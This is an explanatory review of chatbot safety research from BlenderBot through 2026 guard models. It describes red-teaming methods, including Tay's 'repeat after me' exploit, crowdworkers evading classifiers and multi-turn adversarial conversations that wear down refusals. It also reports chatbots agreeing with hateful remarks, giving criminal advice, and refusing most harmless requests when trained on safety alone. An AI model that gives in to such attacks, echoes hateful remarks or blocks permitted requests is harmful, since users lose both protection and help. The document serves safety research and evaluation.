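# Making chatbots safer and less toxic: the 2020 recipes and the methods that followed

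## BlenderBot and why chatbots learn to be offensive

An open-domain chatbot is a program that converses about any subject, unlike a dialogue system that only books tables or answers billing questions. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have built such chatbots from neural networks that learn from large collections of human conversation. The networks learn to converse fluently, but they also learn insults, stereotypes and a tendency to agree with hateful remarks. Here, a toxic reply is one that is insulting, hateful, threatening or obscene. Unsafe replies include toxic replies as well as those that agree with someone else's hateful remark or give dangerous advice.

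The 2020 recipes come from two papers by Facebook AI Research, the laboratory of the company now named Meta. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020) described BlenderBot, which the laboratory released to the public that April, and measured how often its replies were offensive. In October, *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) started from BlenderBot and compared ways of making it safer. The two papers are easy to confuse because their titles begin with the same word and five of the safety paper's six authors had also worked on BlenderBot. The safety paper also has a second title, *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, under which it appeared at a conference in June 2021.

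### Building a chatbot in 2020

BlenderBot is built on a network that takes in the conversation so far and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Roller and colleagues made it in three sizes, with 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. They trained each network in two rounds and then chose a procedure for turning its probabilities into sentences.

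The first round, pretraining, used 1.5 billion comments from Reddit, a site where users discuss almost anything in threads of comments. The network received a thread up to a certain comment and had to predict that comment. If x is the thread and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the comment, training adjusts the parameters to make this quantity as small as possible:

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The formula makes whatever a person wrote more probable, whether the comment was kind or cruel. Roller and colleagues first cleaned the data with nine rules, which dropped comments by known bots, comments with web links and comments of fewer than five characters, among others. None of the rules filtered for offensive language, though the rule against deleted comments may have removed some offensive ones that moderators had taken down.

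Fine-tuning, the second round, continues the same kind of training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Roller and colleagues used four datasets, all of them conversations between crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online:

- ConvAI2 has 140,000 utterances. Pairs of strangers get to know each other, each playing a character sketched in a few sentences.
- Empathetic Dialogues has 50,000. One speaker describes an emotional situation and the other listens and responds with sympathy.
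- Wizard of Wikipedia has 194,000, in which the speakers discuss one of 1,250 topics in depth and draw on passages from Wikipedia.
- Blended Skill Talk has 76,000 and mixes the other three skills. One speaker in each pair could pick lines suggested by bots that had trained on the single-skill datasets.

Together that makes 460,000 utterances, or about one for every 3,000 Reddit comments. They are far cleaner than Reddit because the researchers who collected them told the workers not to use toxic or biased language. The tasks probably helped too, since someone paid to listen sympathetically has little reason to be hostile.

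The last step is decoding, the procedure that picks words from the model's probabilities to form a reply. BlenderBot uses beam search, which keeps the ten most probable partial replies, extends each by every possible token, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the replies are complete. Roller and colleagues also required each reply to be at least 20 tokens long and blocked it from repeating any three-token sequence from itself or from the earlier conversation. These rules don't change the network, but the minimum length made a large difference. When judges compared conversations from the 2.7-billion-parameter model with and without the minimum, they preferred the version with it 83% of the time.

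(A further stage, training from human feedback, came into general use for chatbots later: people judge a chatbot's replies, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and its score guides more training.)

The result was impressive for its time. Judges preferred the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot to Meena, a Google chatbot from the same year, by 75% to 25% when asked which they would rather have a long conversation with. When they compared BlenderBot's conversations with logs of two humans talking, they chose BlenderBot 49% of the time and the humans 51%. Roller and colleagues cautioned that the conversations were short and shallow, and that longer ones would have exposed repetition, contradictions and invented facts.

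### What Reddit teaches

Much of chatbots' offensiveness comes from imitation. People insult each other online, and a network that learns to predict their comments learns to produce insults. This doesn't fully explain why chatbots also tend to agree with hateful remarks, but *Just Say No* (Baheti, Sap and colleagues, 2021) offers a plausible explanation based on how people use Reddit.

Researchers collected 2,000 Reddit threads, half at random and half because a classifier had marked the last comment as offensive. Two models then added a reply to each thread: DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on 147 million Reddit threads, and GPT-3, a general language model from OpenAI. Five crowdworkers labelled whether each comment was offensive and what stance it took towards each earlier comment. Human users agreed with the comment in 42% of replies to offensive comments and 13% of replies to safe ones. Both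 models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. Automatic labelling suggested that BlenderBot also agreed more often with offensive comments.

Baheti and colleagues suspect that most readers who dislike an offensive comment do not reply to it, so the replies a network learns from come disproportionately from people who approve. The stance labels behind the percentages are rough. The workers' agreement on them was low (0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and a reply counted as agreeing if as few as two of the five thought so. But an automatic count over five million threads found the same pattern, with users about three times as likely to agree with offensive comments, so the direction of the effect seems reliable, though its size is uncertain.

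This kind of agreement is hard to detect because the offence depends on what the chatbot is agreeing with. "I agree with you!" is harmless after a remark about the weather but offensive after a hostile remark about an ethnic group. In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) named this failure the Yea-sayer or ELIZA effect, after a 1960s chatbot that turned users' own words back at them. They distinguished it from the Instigator or Tay effect, in which the chatbot itself produces the harmful content, and from the Impostor effect, in which it gives unfit advice where safety is at stake. In their example of the last, a person on the painkiller OxyContin asked Apple's assistant Siri how many drinks they could have that evening. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock, and the person concluded that drinking was fine until then.

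Dinan and colleagues also cautioned against blaming the data alone. Design choices can amplify bias in the data, and developers at the time scored their chatbots on how human or engaging they seemed, which doesn't measure harm to the user.

### BlenderBot before and after fine-tuning

If BlenderBot learns to be offensive from Reddit, fine-tuning it on polite conversation should make it less so. Roller and colleagues tested this on the smallest BlenderBot, which has 90 million parameters. They gave it openings from real Reddit and ConvAI2 conversations and collected its replies before and after fine-tuning. They checked the replies with a word list, which flags any reply containing a listed offensive term, and a safety classifier, a separate network trained to label messages as safe or unsafe. The classifier can also catch insults made of ordinary words. For comparison, they ran the same checks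 on the replies that people had written.

| Who wrote the reply | Reddit openings: word list | Reddit openings: classifier | ConvAI2 openings: word list | ConvAI2 openings: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 12.9% | 18.5% | 0.32% | 3.8% |
| Model after pretraining only | 4.4% | 17.8% | 0.10% | 12.1% |
| Model after fine-tuning | 0.6% | 9.5% | 0.05% | 1.6% |

Before the model was fine-tuned, the classifier flagged 17.8% of its replies to Reddit openings, close to the 18.5% it flagged among Reddit users' own replies. On ConvAI2, where the openings were friendly, it flagged 12.1% of the model's replies but only 3.8% of the human ones. The pretrained model was reproducing Reddit's offensive language even in friendly conversations. Fine-tuning reduced the model's rate on ConvAI2 to 1.6%, below the human rate, and roughly halved its rate on Reddit, to 9.5%.

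A model can also be offensive without swearing. After fine-tuning, the word list flagged 0.6% of replies to Reddit openings and the classifier flagged 9.5%, so the great majority of the replies the classifier flagged contained no listed word. Some of these will have been false alarms, but Baheti and colleagues found a similar pattern when people labelled the replies. DialoGPT's developers had removed threads with offensive phrases from its training data, and only 3.35% of the DialoGPT replies that crowdworkers judged offensive contained profanity, compared with 66.47% of the offensive replies by Reddit users.

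Making the model larger does not seem to solve the problem. Xu and colleagues repeated the measurement on the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot, with 2,000 openings from each source. The share flagged by the classifier fell from 19.3% to 10.0% on Reddit openings and from 8.1% to 1.8% on ConvAI2. These rates are close to those for the 90-million-parameter model, but the two sets should not be mixed because the models and samples differ.

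### Copying the other speaker

Roller and colleagues warned that also removing offensive comments from the pretraining data would not be enough, because such models tend to copy their current context, so an unsafe message from a user could still provoke an unsafe reply.

The tendency arises because the chatbot computes the most probable reply to the words in front of it, rather than answering from a stock of opinions. In human conversation, a probable reply takes up the other person's subject, vocabulary and mood. Roller and colleagues observed that if a user mentioned having a dog, BlenderBot tended to say that it had one too and loved walking it, and it claimed to like the same bands as the user. They noted that people can find this engaging, and that their evaluation was unlikely to penalise it. The same tendency leads the chatbot to express contempt for a group of people when the user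 does.

The rule against repeating three-token sequences offers little protection here. It stops the chatbot from repeating a slogan at length, but the chatbot can still endorse the slogan in different words.

Clean training data may even leave a model less prepared for abuse, because the data contains no examples of people responding well to insults. Xu and colleagues argued that a model without exposure to offensive language would not learn how to answer a hostile message and might simply copy it. Dinan and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which Amanda Cercas Curry and Verena Rieser sent abusive messages to chatbots trained on clean data. Some of the replies read as flirtatious, and others were aggressive.

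How much this matters depends on the users. If they are as civil as the conversation partners in ConvAI2, a chatbot that copies its context will mostly be civil too.

### Tay and the hostile user

Microsoft's chatbot Tay provides the best-known evidence of what users will do. The company released Tay, which had the persona of a teenage girl, on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Engineers had trained it on anonymised public data and some material written by comedians, and had designed it to keep learning from the people who talked to it. As IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) recounts, a post on the message board 4chan soon linked to the account and urged readers to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Within 16 hours Tay had sent more than 95,000 tweets, many of them abusive, and Microsoft suspended the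 account.

Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users, but that was only part of the explanation. Tay would repeat any sentence if a user wrote "repeat after me", and The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) found, from a search of Tay's tweets, that many of the worst were copies obtained this way. Tay wrote others without such a prompt. In the middle of an unremarkable exchange, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) reports that when the reporter teased Tay about its taste in pop music, Tay replied with a remark about rape.

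Microsoft said that it had built filters into Tay, run user studies and stress-tested the system. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, argued that this was beside the point, because software that changes through its interactions with the public always has this kind of weakness. They wrote that developers should therefore expect such behaviour even when they cannot foresee its exact form. They regarded human monitoring during the first 24 hours as the least that Microsoft owed the public, and thought it would have kept anyone from seeing the offensive tweets. That seems optimistic, since Tay was sending about 100 tweets a minute, more than a small team could read before each one went out. Their broader argument, that attacks are a normal part of use, has held up better.

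Unlike Tay, BlenderBot finished training before its release, and nothing a user types changes its parameters, so a crowd from 4chan could not have made it offensive to other users. A hostile user can still fill the context of a single conversation with offensive language for BlenderBot to copy.

People also abuse chatbots without an organised campaign. Xu and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Hill and colleagues, which found that profanity rose almost thirtyfold when people talked to the chatbot Cleverbot instead of another person. They also cite work suggesting that one in ten conversations between a human and a bot may contain unprovoked abuse from the human.

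BlenderBot's own evaluation produced impressive results, but only with well-behaved partners. Roller and colleagues ran a safety classifier on the crowdworkers' messages and discarded the conversations it flagged. That was a reasonable way to measure conversational skill, but it didn't test how the chatbot responded to provocation. When Xu and colleagues tested replies to conversations in which people had deliberately tried to draw out something unsafe, the advantage of polite fine-tuning disappeared. Judges found 55% of the fine-tuned model's replies acceptable, compared with 57.2% for the model trained only on Reddit.

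### Safe, dull, or both

That last pair of figures comes from human judges, the third way of measuring safety after word lists and classifiers. In the test by Xu and colleagues, three people independently rated each reply. Human judgement is slow and expensive, but some comparisons require it. If a chatbot already screens its replies with a classifier, grading it with the same classifier will make it look perfect, and grading it with a different one mostly measures how similar the two classifiers are. Automatic scores are also biased, for instance against some dialects of English.

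Conversational quality needs its own measures, such as perplexity and F1. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of a human conversation. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. F1 measures how much the words of a generated reply overlap with those of the reply a person actually wrote, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a complete match. (Researchers also use F1 to grade safety classifiers, where it combines the share of unsafe messages caught with the share of alarms that were correct.) Both measures are easy to compute, but they are imperfect substitutes for asking people what they enjoy. The largest BlenderBot had a lower perplexity than the middle-sized one, yet judges in a direct comparison preferred talking to the middle-sized one 56% of the time.

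For this reason, both papers ultimately rely on engagingness. Judges read two conversations, each between a person and a different chatbot, and say which chatbot they would rather have a long conversation with.

Safety and engagingness have to be judged together, because a chatbot can easily achieve one by giving up the other. Xu and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that answers every message with "I don't know how to respond", which will never offend anyone but which nobody will want to talk to. A chatbot that enthusiastically discusses any subject will eventually discuss one it shouldn't. Xu and colleagues doubted that this conflict was unavoidable, since some people are engaging without insulting anyone, and they set out to find chatbots as engaging as BlenderBot but safer.

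Dodging also leads to over-refusal, in which the chatbot declines or deflects a harmless message. Baheti and colleagues objected to systems that stop the conversation whenever a classifier detects offensive input, because the classifiers of the time often raised false alarms. An average can hide this problem, which affects users who have done nothing wrong.

Evasion does not guarantee safety either. After Tay, Microsoft released Zo, which was active from 2016 to 2019. According to IEEE Spectrum, Zo shut down conversations about politics and religion and left if the user persisted. Yet when researchers tested it with the claim that women exaggerate their problems at work, Zo answered "Heck women" and added a sad face, in an exchange that Dinan and colleagues reproduce.

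## Bot-Adversarial Dialogue and the safety layer

A safety layer can make a chatbot safer without changing the chatbot itself. It places a classifier between the chatbot and the user, and when the classifier flags a message, the user receives a prepared reply instead. The layer can be no better than its classifier, and in 2019 people could easily fool the available classifiers.

### Training on the messages that fool the classifier

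In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) used this weakness to collect training data. Emily Dinan later worked on both of the 2020 papers. They started with a classifier trained on Wikipedia Toxic Comments, a public collection of comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. The classifier reached an F1 of 83 out of 100 on held-out comments from the same collection, a respectable score for the time.

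They then asked crowdworkers to write messages that the workers considered offensive but the classifier would label safe. A message counted as offensive if it would be out of place in a friendly conversation with someone you had just met online. Workers could earn up to five points per round, with two attempts at each point, and they averaged 4.56 in the first round.

The researchers collected 1,000 of these messages, added 800 to the training data and kept the rest for tuning and testing. They then retrained the classifier and repeated the process twice. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the newest one. The workers' average fell to 2.56 points and then to 1.6.

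To test whether the contest itself mattered, or only the extra data, Dinan and colleagues collected another 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to beat. Of these, 18.2% contained profanity, compared with 2.6% of the messages from the first adversarial round and 1.2% from the third. Workers in the contest relied more on negation, figures of speech and background knowledge. A classifier trained on the ordinary offensive messages scored 41.8 on the adversarial ones, while one trained on adversarial messages scored 67.6. But adversarial training also lowered the share of alarms that were correct on the Wikipedia comments, from 85% to 71%.

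In a fourth round, workers saw part of a friendly conversation and had to continue it offensively. Their average score rose again, to 2.89 points, although they faced the best classifier so far. The context let them imply an insult without stating it. One worker told a partner who loved reading that reading the menu didn't count. A classifier given the earlier conversation along with the new message scored 66.4 on this material, compared with 59.0 for one given only the message.

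### Provoking the chatbot itself

People wrote all of those messages, but a safety layer must also catch unsafe messages from the chatbot. A chatbot agreeing with a hateful remark doesn't sound much like a person trying to be insulting. For Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, Xu and colleagues therefore asked workers to try to make a chatbot say something unsafe, and trained the classifier on the whole conversation.

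Each conversation lasted 14 turns, and the worker spoke first. The worker labelled every chatbot reply by estimating what share of people would consider it unsafe: almost nobody, less than 10%, less than half, or more than half. Three other workers then checked the labels. The collection has 5,784 conversations and 78,874 utterances from both sides. About 40% of the utterances are offensive, and chatbots wrote a third of those. The chatbot's reply was offensive about a third of the time after an offensive message from the worker, and 12.9% of the time after an inoffensive one.

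The labels are only moderately consistent. When Xu and colleagues had at least three people classify each utterance, agreement on whether it was offensive at all was 0.53, where 1 is perfect.

They also studied what made the attacks succeed, since an attack that fails produces little useful data. They used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of an unsafe reply. (Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.)

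Many workers started with profanity, which existing classifiers already caught, so new instructions suggested open questions on sensitive subjects instead. This doubled the odds of an unsafe reply according to the labels workers gave during the chat, but raised them by only about a fifth according to the people who checked the labels afterwards. Workers who are trying to provoke a chatbot may be too quick to label its replies unsafe.

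Longer conversations also helped workers draw out unsafe replies. The odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 15% with each further utterance, which compounds to roughly a fivefold increase between the chatbot's first reply and its last. Xu and colleagues think that workers gradually discovered the weaknesses of the particular chatbot they were talking to. Workers who returned for more conversations were better from the start than those who didn't, and they improved with practice, so letting people return made the collection more efficient.

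### One message through the two-stage system

Xu and colleagues trained a new classifier on these conversations together with the older data and combined it with the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot. The result is a two-stage system. In one of their test conversations, a user remarks that they make fun of old people, who are gross. The system handles the remark as follows:

1. The classifier examines the user's message along with the messages just before it. If it flags the message, the system goes straight to step 4.
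2. Otherwise BlenderBot drafts a reply. On its own, BlenderBot answered this remark by agreeing that old people are gross and adding that it liked playing with its dogs in the park.
3. The classifier examines the draft in the same way. If it finds nothing wrong, the user receives the draft.
4. If the classifier has flagged either message, the user receives a non sequitur, a prepared reply that changes the subject to a harmless topic. The system picks the topic at random from a list of 1,087. In this case, it proposed talking about the musician Gary Numan.

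The non sequitur becomes part of the conversation that BlenderBot receives at the next turn, so BlenderBot can continue naturally if the user takes up the new topic.

Checking both the user's message and the system's reply gives two chances to catch a bad exchange, but both checks can fail. When a user asked whether it had a least favourite country, the system replied that it lived in the United States and hated it there. Neither the question nor the answer contained anything a classifier would easily recognise as offensive.

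### How much safer the chatbot became

On utterances from the new conversations, the adversarially trained classifier scored an F1 of 80.8, while the best classifiers trained without the new data scored about 61. Most of the gain came from the adversarial data, and context added a little, since a version that received only the last utterance still scored 78.3. Classifiers that received six utterances did no better than those that received four.

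To test the replies a user would see, Xu and colleagues took 180 conversations from the adversarial collection and had human judges rate each system's next reply. The OK rate is the share of replies the judges found acceptable. The table also gives each rate's margin of error, the share of judges who preferred the system to plain BlenderBot, and how often the system changed the subject in ordinary, friendly conversations.

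| System | OK rate | Margin (95%) | Preferred to plain BlenderBot | Non sequiturs in ordinary conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot alone | 55.0% | ±7.3 | – | – |
| GPT-2 | 59.4% | ±7.2 | 23% | – |
| BlenderBot + 2019 classifier | 78.2% | ±6.0 | 55% | 4.9% |
| BlenderBot + new base classifier | 87.2% | ±4.9 | 45% | 2.6% |
| BlenderBot + adversarially trained classifier | 94.4% | ±3.4 | 47% | 0.3% |
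| BlenderBot + topic classifier | 73.3% | ±6.5 | 37% | 8.0% |
| BlenderBot + adversarially trained and topic classifiers | 96.6% | ±2.6 | 51% | 4.8% |

(GPT-2 is a general language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The base classifier has the same design as the adversarially trained one but did not learn from the new conversations.)

With only 180 conversations, some of the differences could be luck. The margins come from the standard error of a proportion. If a system has an OK rate of p on n conversations, the standard error is

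SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and a 95% margin is 1.96 times that. For BlenderBot alone, SE = √(0.55 × 0.45/180) = 0.037, which gives a margin of 7.3 percentage points either way. The standard error of the difference between two systems is √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

By this measure, the safety layer clearly works. Even the 2019 classifier raised BlenderBot's OK rate by 23.2 points, with a margin of 9.4. The gains from the 2019 classifier to the new base classifier (9.0 points, margin 7.8) and from the base classifier to the adversarially trained one (7.2 points, margin 5.9) also exceed their margins, though not by much. The 4.4-point difference between BlenderBot and GPT-2 is within its margin, as is the 2.2-point gain from adding a topic classifier to the adversarially trained one. The margins are calculated as if each system had answered a separate sample of conversations. Since they all answered the same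 ones, comparing them one conversation at a time would probably give smaller margins, but that requires the individual judgements.

The choice of test conversations is a bigger concern than the sample size. The adversarially trained classifier learned from conversations that resembled those in the test, since workers produced both sets under the same instructions and mostly with the same chatbots. Some of its advantage must come from this resemblance. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance but point out that conversations between people and chatbots are closer to actual use than the older test sets, which contain only human writing.

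In addition, nobody had attacked the winning system. The 180 test conversations come from attacks on plain BlenderBot and five variants of it, 30 from each, and none of the six used the adversarially trained classifier. In the 2019 contest, workers who could test their messages against the latest classifier still found ones it missed, even after two rounds of retraining. The 94.4% is therefore probably higher than the system would have scored against people who could probe it. The choice of conversations may also have favored GPT-2, since the workers were looking for BlenderBot's weaknesses.

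### What the layer costs

The adversarially trained classifier seems to have done little harm to conversation quality. Judges preferred the two-stage system to plain BlenderBot 47% of the time, which is not significantly different from half. In ordinary conversations, only 0.3% of its replies were non sequiturs. The base classifier triggered them far more often, so better training data made the layer both safer and less intrusive. But the users were crowdworkers making small talk, and the rate may well be higher for someone describing harassment they have suffered.

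Avoiding whole subjects hurt BlenderBot more. Xu and colleagues trained a second classifier to recognise politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex and relationships, using Reddit forums devoted to each. It worked well for politics and religion, with an F1 of about 88, but poorly for sex and relationships, at 45. The safety classifier flagged fewer than 10% of the messages in a set of conversations about these subjects, which suggests they are mostly separate from offensive language. With the topic classifier alone, BlenderBot lost to its plain version by 37% to 63%, the only significant loss among the two-stage systems.

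The loss disappeared when the same topic classifier worked alongside a safety classifier, and Xu and colleagues could not explain why. The loss is therefore weak evidence that people dislike a chatbot that won't talk about religion or politics. Chance may be part of the explanation. Xu and colleagues compared seven two-stage systems with plain BlenderBot, and even if none of the seven differed from it, there would have been about a 30% chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level. They preferred to deploy a safety classifier without the topic classifier, which fired about three times as often.

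A safety layer also requires the operator to run two models instead of one, and anyone who downloads an openly released chatbot can leave the classifier out. For these reasons, Xu and colleagues also tried to train safe replies into BlenderBot itself, although this improved the OK rate less.

### From safety classifiers to guard models

The 2020 classifiers learned one standard of what is unsafe from their labelled examples, so an operator who wanted a different standard needed new examples and had to retrain the classifier. Later safety layers use language models, called guard models, that take the standard as part of their input.

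*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example from Meta. Meta's specialists in attacking chatbots labelled 13,997 prompts and responses. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on three-quarters of these examples and kept the rest for testing. Llama Guard's input contains a list of forbidden categories, such as violence and hate or criminal planning, followed by the conversation and an instruction to assess either the user or the chatbot. The output is "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the categories that apply if it is unsafe. The probability of the first word serves as a score, so an operator can set a stricter or looser threshold.

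It helps to assess the user and the chatbot separately because an innocent question can get a bad answer. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot advises stealing one from a zoo. Only the answer is unsafe, and it falls under criminal planning.

A model trained on one list might memorise it and ignore changes. To prevent this, Inan and colleagues altered the list in some training examples. In some, they removed categories irrelevant to the conversation, which left the right answer unchanged. In others, they removed every category the conversation violated and changed the right answer to "safe", so the model had to use the list it was given to answer correctly.

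The researchers measured the results by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a system's scores separate unsafe messages from safe ones across all thresholds. A perfect result is 1. On their own test of user messages, Llama Guard scored 0.945 and OpenAI's moderation service 0.764. On OpenAI's test set, Llama Guard scored 0.847 and OpenAI's service 0.856, but adding a few examples to Llama Guard's input raised its score to 0.872. As with the 2020 classifiers, each system did best on data like its own. Both did much worse on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots that neither had trained on, where Llama Guard scored 0.626 and OpenAI's service 0.588.

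*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents a newer family of guard models, built by the Qwen team in three sizes and covering 119 languages and dialects. Its main innovation is a third label, "controversial", for messages that a reasonable operator might or might not allow. To find such messages, the team trained pairs of models on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples, so that one model was more permissive than the other. When the two models classified a message differently, the team labelled it controversial. The system treats these messages as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

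The two modes, which differ only in how they treat borderline cases, show how much a score depends on the test's standard. On ToxicChat, the largest Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, which has stricter labels, it had 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode.

This also affects the headline results. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives Qwen3Guard an average F1 of 90.0 on English user messages, against 79.4 for Llama Guard 3 and 75.9 for Llama Guard 4. But the 90.0 uses whichever mode did better on each test, and an operator normally has to choose one in advance. With a single mode throughout, the average falls to about 86, slightly below the competing model PolyGuard, at 87.0. Qwen3Guard's lead is more solid on chatbot replies, where it averages 83.6 in strict mode and the best competitor, WildGuard, averages 79.9.

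Guard models have continued to improve in 2026, but unevenly. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports an average F1 of 92.1 across seven tests of user messages. The model scores 100 on a set of plainly dangerous requests and 84.5 on ToxicChat, its weakest result. Offensive conversation, the original problem with BlenderBot, is still harder to recognise than an obviously dangerous request.

The leading models score close together in some comparisons. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which uses a different mix of tests, reports scores between 82.75 and 84.91 for four guard models. False alarms also remain common. WildGuard was right about only 77% of a set of harmless messages that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito.

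Guard models now take much less computing power to run. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes one with 0.3 billion parameters, about the size of the smaller 2020 classifiers. It comes within 1.7 points of the best average score on user messages and responds up to 16.6 times faster than guard models built on larger language models. Speed matters because the user has to wait while a safety layer checks a complete draft. To avoid this wait, one version of the Qwen team's Qwen3Guard checks each token as the chatbot produces it and can stop an unsafe reply partway through.

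A guard model's score can also be used to train a chatbot, but rewarding safety alone can make the chatbot refuse too often. When the Qwen team rewarded a small chatbot only for replies that Qwen3Guard considered safe, its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. About nine in ten of the test requests were harmful, so a high rate was expected, but 96.6% means that the chatbot also refused at least about two-thirds of the harmless ones. When the team added a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing, the refusal rate fell to 5.3%. WildGuard still classified 98.1% of the replies as safe, while a large language model used as a second judge classified 86.5% as safe.

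### Long conversations

In 2020, workers got more unsafe replies the longer they talked to the chatbots, and their conversations ended after 14 turns. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured what happens when a hostile user keeps going. They tested three openly available models, each with a request for medical advice that should come from a professional and a request for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of each model played the user and kept pursuing the request. Llama Guard 4 judged every reply.

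For the first six replies, the researchers generated two alternatives at every turn and followed every path, producing 2,048 complete paths per conversation tree. The number of paths doubles with each message, so for longer conversations they followed a sample of 2,500 for each model and request, up to the 51st reply. The table shows the share of replies that Llama Guard 4 judged safe.

| Model | Medical: 1st reply | 6th | 51st | Weapons: 1st reply | 6th | 51st |
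|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90% | 46% | 28% | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 43% | 22% | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 85% | 38% | 15% | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The chatbots' first replies were safe 85 to 100% of the time. That range fell to 38 to 61% by the sixth reply and 15 to 44% by the 51st. As the conversations went on, Llama Guard 4 rated more of the simulated users' messages as safe but fewer of the chatbots' replies, so the decline did not come from the users becoming more extreme. Salmani and Lewis suggest that a chatbot's earlier concessions stay in its context and make further concessions more likely, though they did not test this explanation separately.

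The exact percentages are uncertain because the study covers only two requests and its judge, Llama Guard 4, can make mistakes. It had one of the lowest averages in the Qwen team's comparison, and Salmani and Lewis note that an increasingly hostile conversation may influence how a guard model scores a reply. But the steep early decline appeared with all three models and both requests, so occasional misjudgements are unlikely to explain it.

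None of the chatbots had a safety layer. A layer that used Llama Guard 4 to check replies would, by definition, have blocked every reply that the study counted as unsafe. In that sense, the results support adding one. They also suggest that checking only the user's messages would become less effective over time, because more and more of them would pass.

Even a safety layer with a high OK rate on single replies offers limited protection against a persistent attacker. Suppose that each reply in a hostile conversation has a 5.6% chance of being unsafe, the failure rate of the adversarially trained system of 2020, and that failures are independent. The chance of at least one unsafe reply is then 1 − 0.944⁷, or about 33%, over the seven replies of a 14-turn conversation, and about 95% over 51 replies. Real failures are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

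One response is to keep a record of risk across the whole conversation. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes tracking how far the subject has drifted, what the user has disclosed, and whether the chatbot's refusals are softening. It measures success partly by how soon the system detects a problem. Tests are also shifting toward multi-turn conversations. *CompanionSafe* (2026) describes a test of companion chatbots, which play a friend or partner, using 1,300 simulated conversations at each of four lengths (one, three, five and seven turns).

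### What the chatbot remembers

Many newer systems store a summary of a long conversation instead of the full text and feed it back to the model later, which gives offensive material another way past a filter. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined this in agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out longer tasks and often work with other agents. The study simulated 200 pairs of online discussions. The first agent to respond was told to be hostile in one discussion of each pair and constructive in the other. The other agents had neutral instructions and received a running summary of the discussion along with the message they were answering.

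A toxicity classifier scored every summary and reply from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for toxic. All of the summaries scored below the threshold. Those from the hostile discussions averaged 0.085, because summarising had removed the insults, but the replies written after them averaged 0.141, compared with 0.001 in the constructive discussions. Most replies in the hostile discussions were mild, but the worst 5% scored above 0.93.

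Part of this effect came from the message each agent was answering, which could itself be hostile. When Wang and colleagues removed that message and left only the summary, the gap between hostile and constructive discussions shrank from 0.140 to 0.097. A summary can report that a discussion has become heated without using offensive words, and an agent that receives it may still respond with hostility.

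The filter worked much better on the incoming messages than on the finished summaries. Rewriting finished summaries that the classifier flagged left a gap of 0.086, because the summaries contained little that the classifier could detect. Rewriting toxic messages before the system summarised them reduced the gap to 0.0006. These results are for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. With Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller open model, the gap was only 0.015 even without protection, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the model.

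## Experiments in filtering the training data

Data filtering removes offensive text before a chatbot can learn from it. Filtering is done only once and, unlike a safety layer, doesn't add a second model that has to be run with the chatbot and could be left out.

Polite fine-tuning data comes too late for this, so Xu and colleagues filtered the pretraining data.

### Dropping comments and dropping authors

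"Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots" compared two filters that relied on a safety classifier. The first dropped a training example, made up of a thread and the comment the network had to predict, if the classifier flagged either part. The second dropped everything a person had written if the classifier flagged more than 12% of their posts.

Xu and colleagues trained a new network on each filtered dataset, using 400 million parameters rather than 2.7 billion to save computing power. They then ran a classifier on the networks' replies to Reddit openings.

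| Pretraining data | Data left | Flagged before fine-tuning | Flagged after fine-tuning | Perplexity before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100% | 15.9% | not reported | 17.3 |
| Filtered by author | 30% | 11.1% | 6.4% | 17.2 |
| Filtered by comment | 70% | 5.8% | 6.8% | 17.2 |

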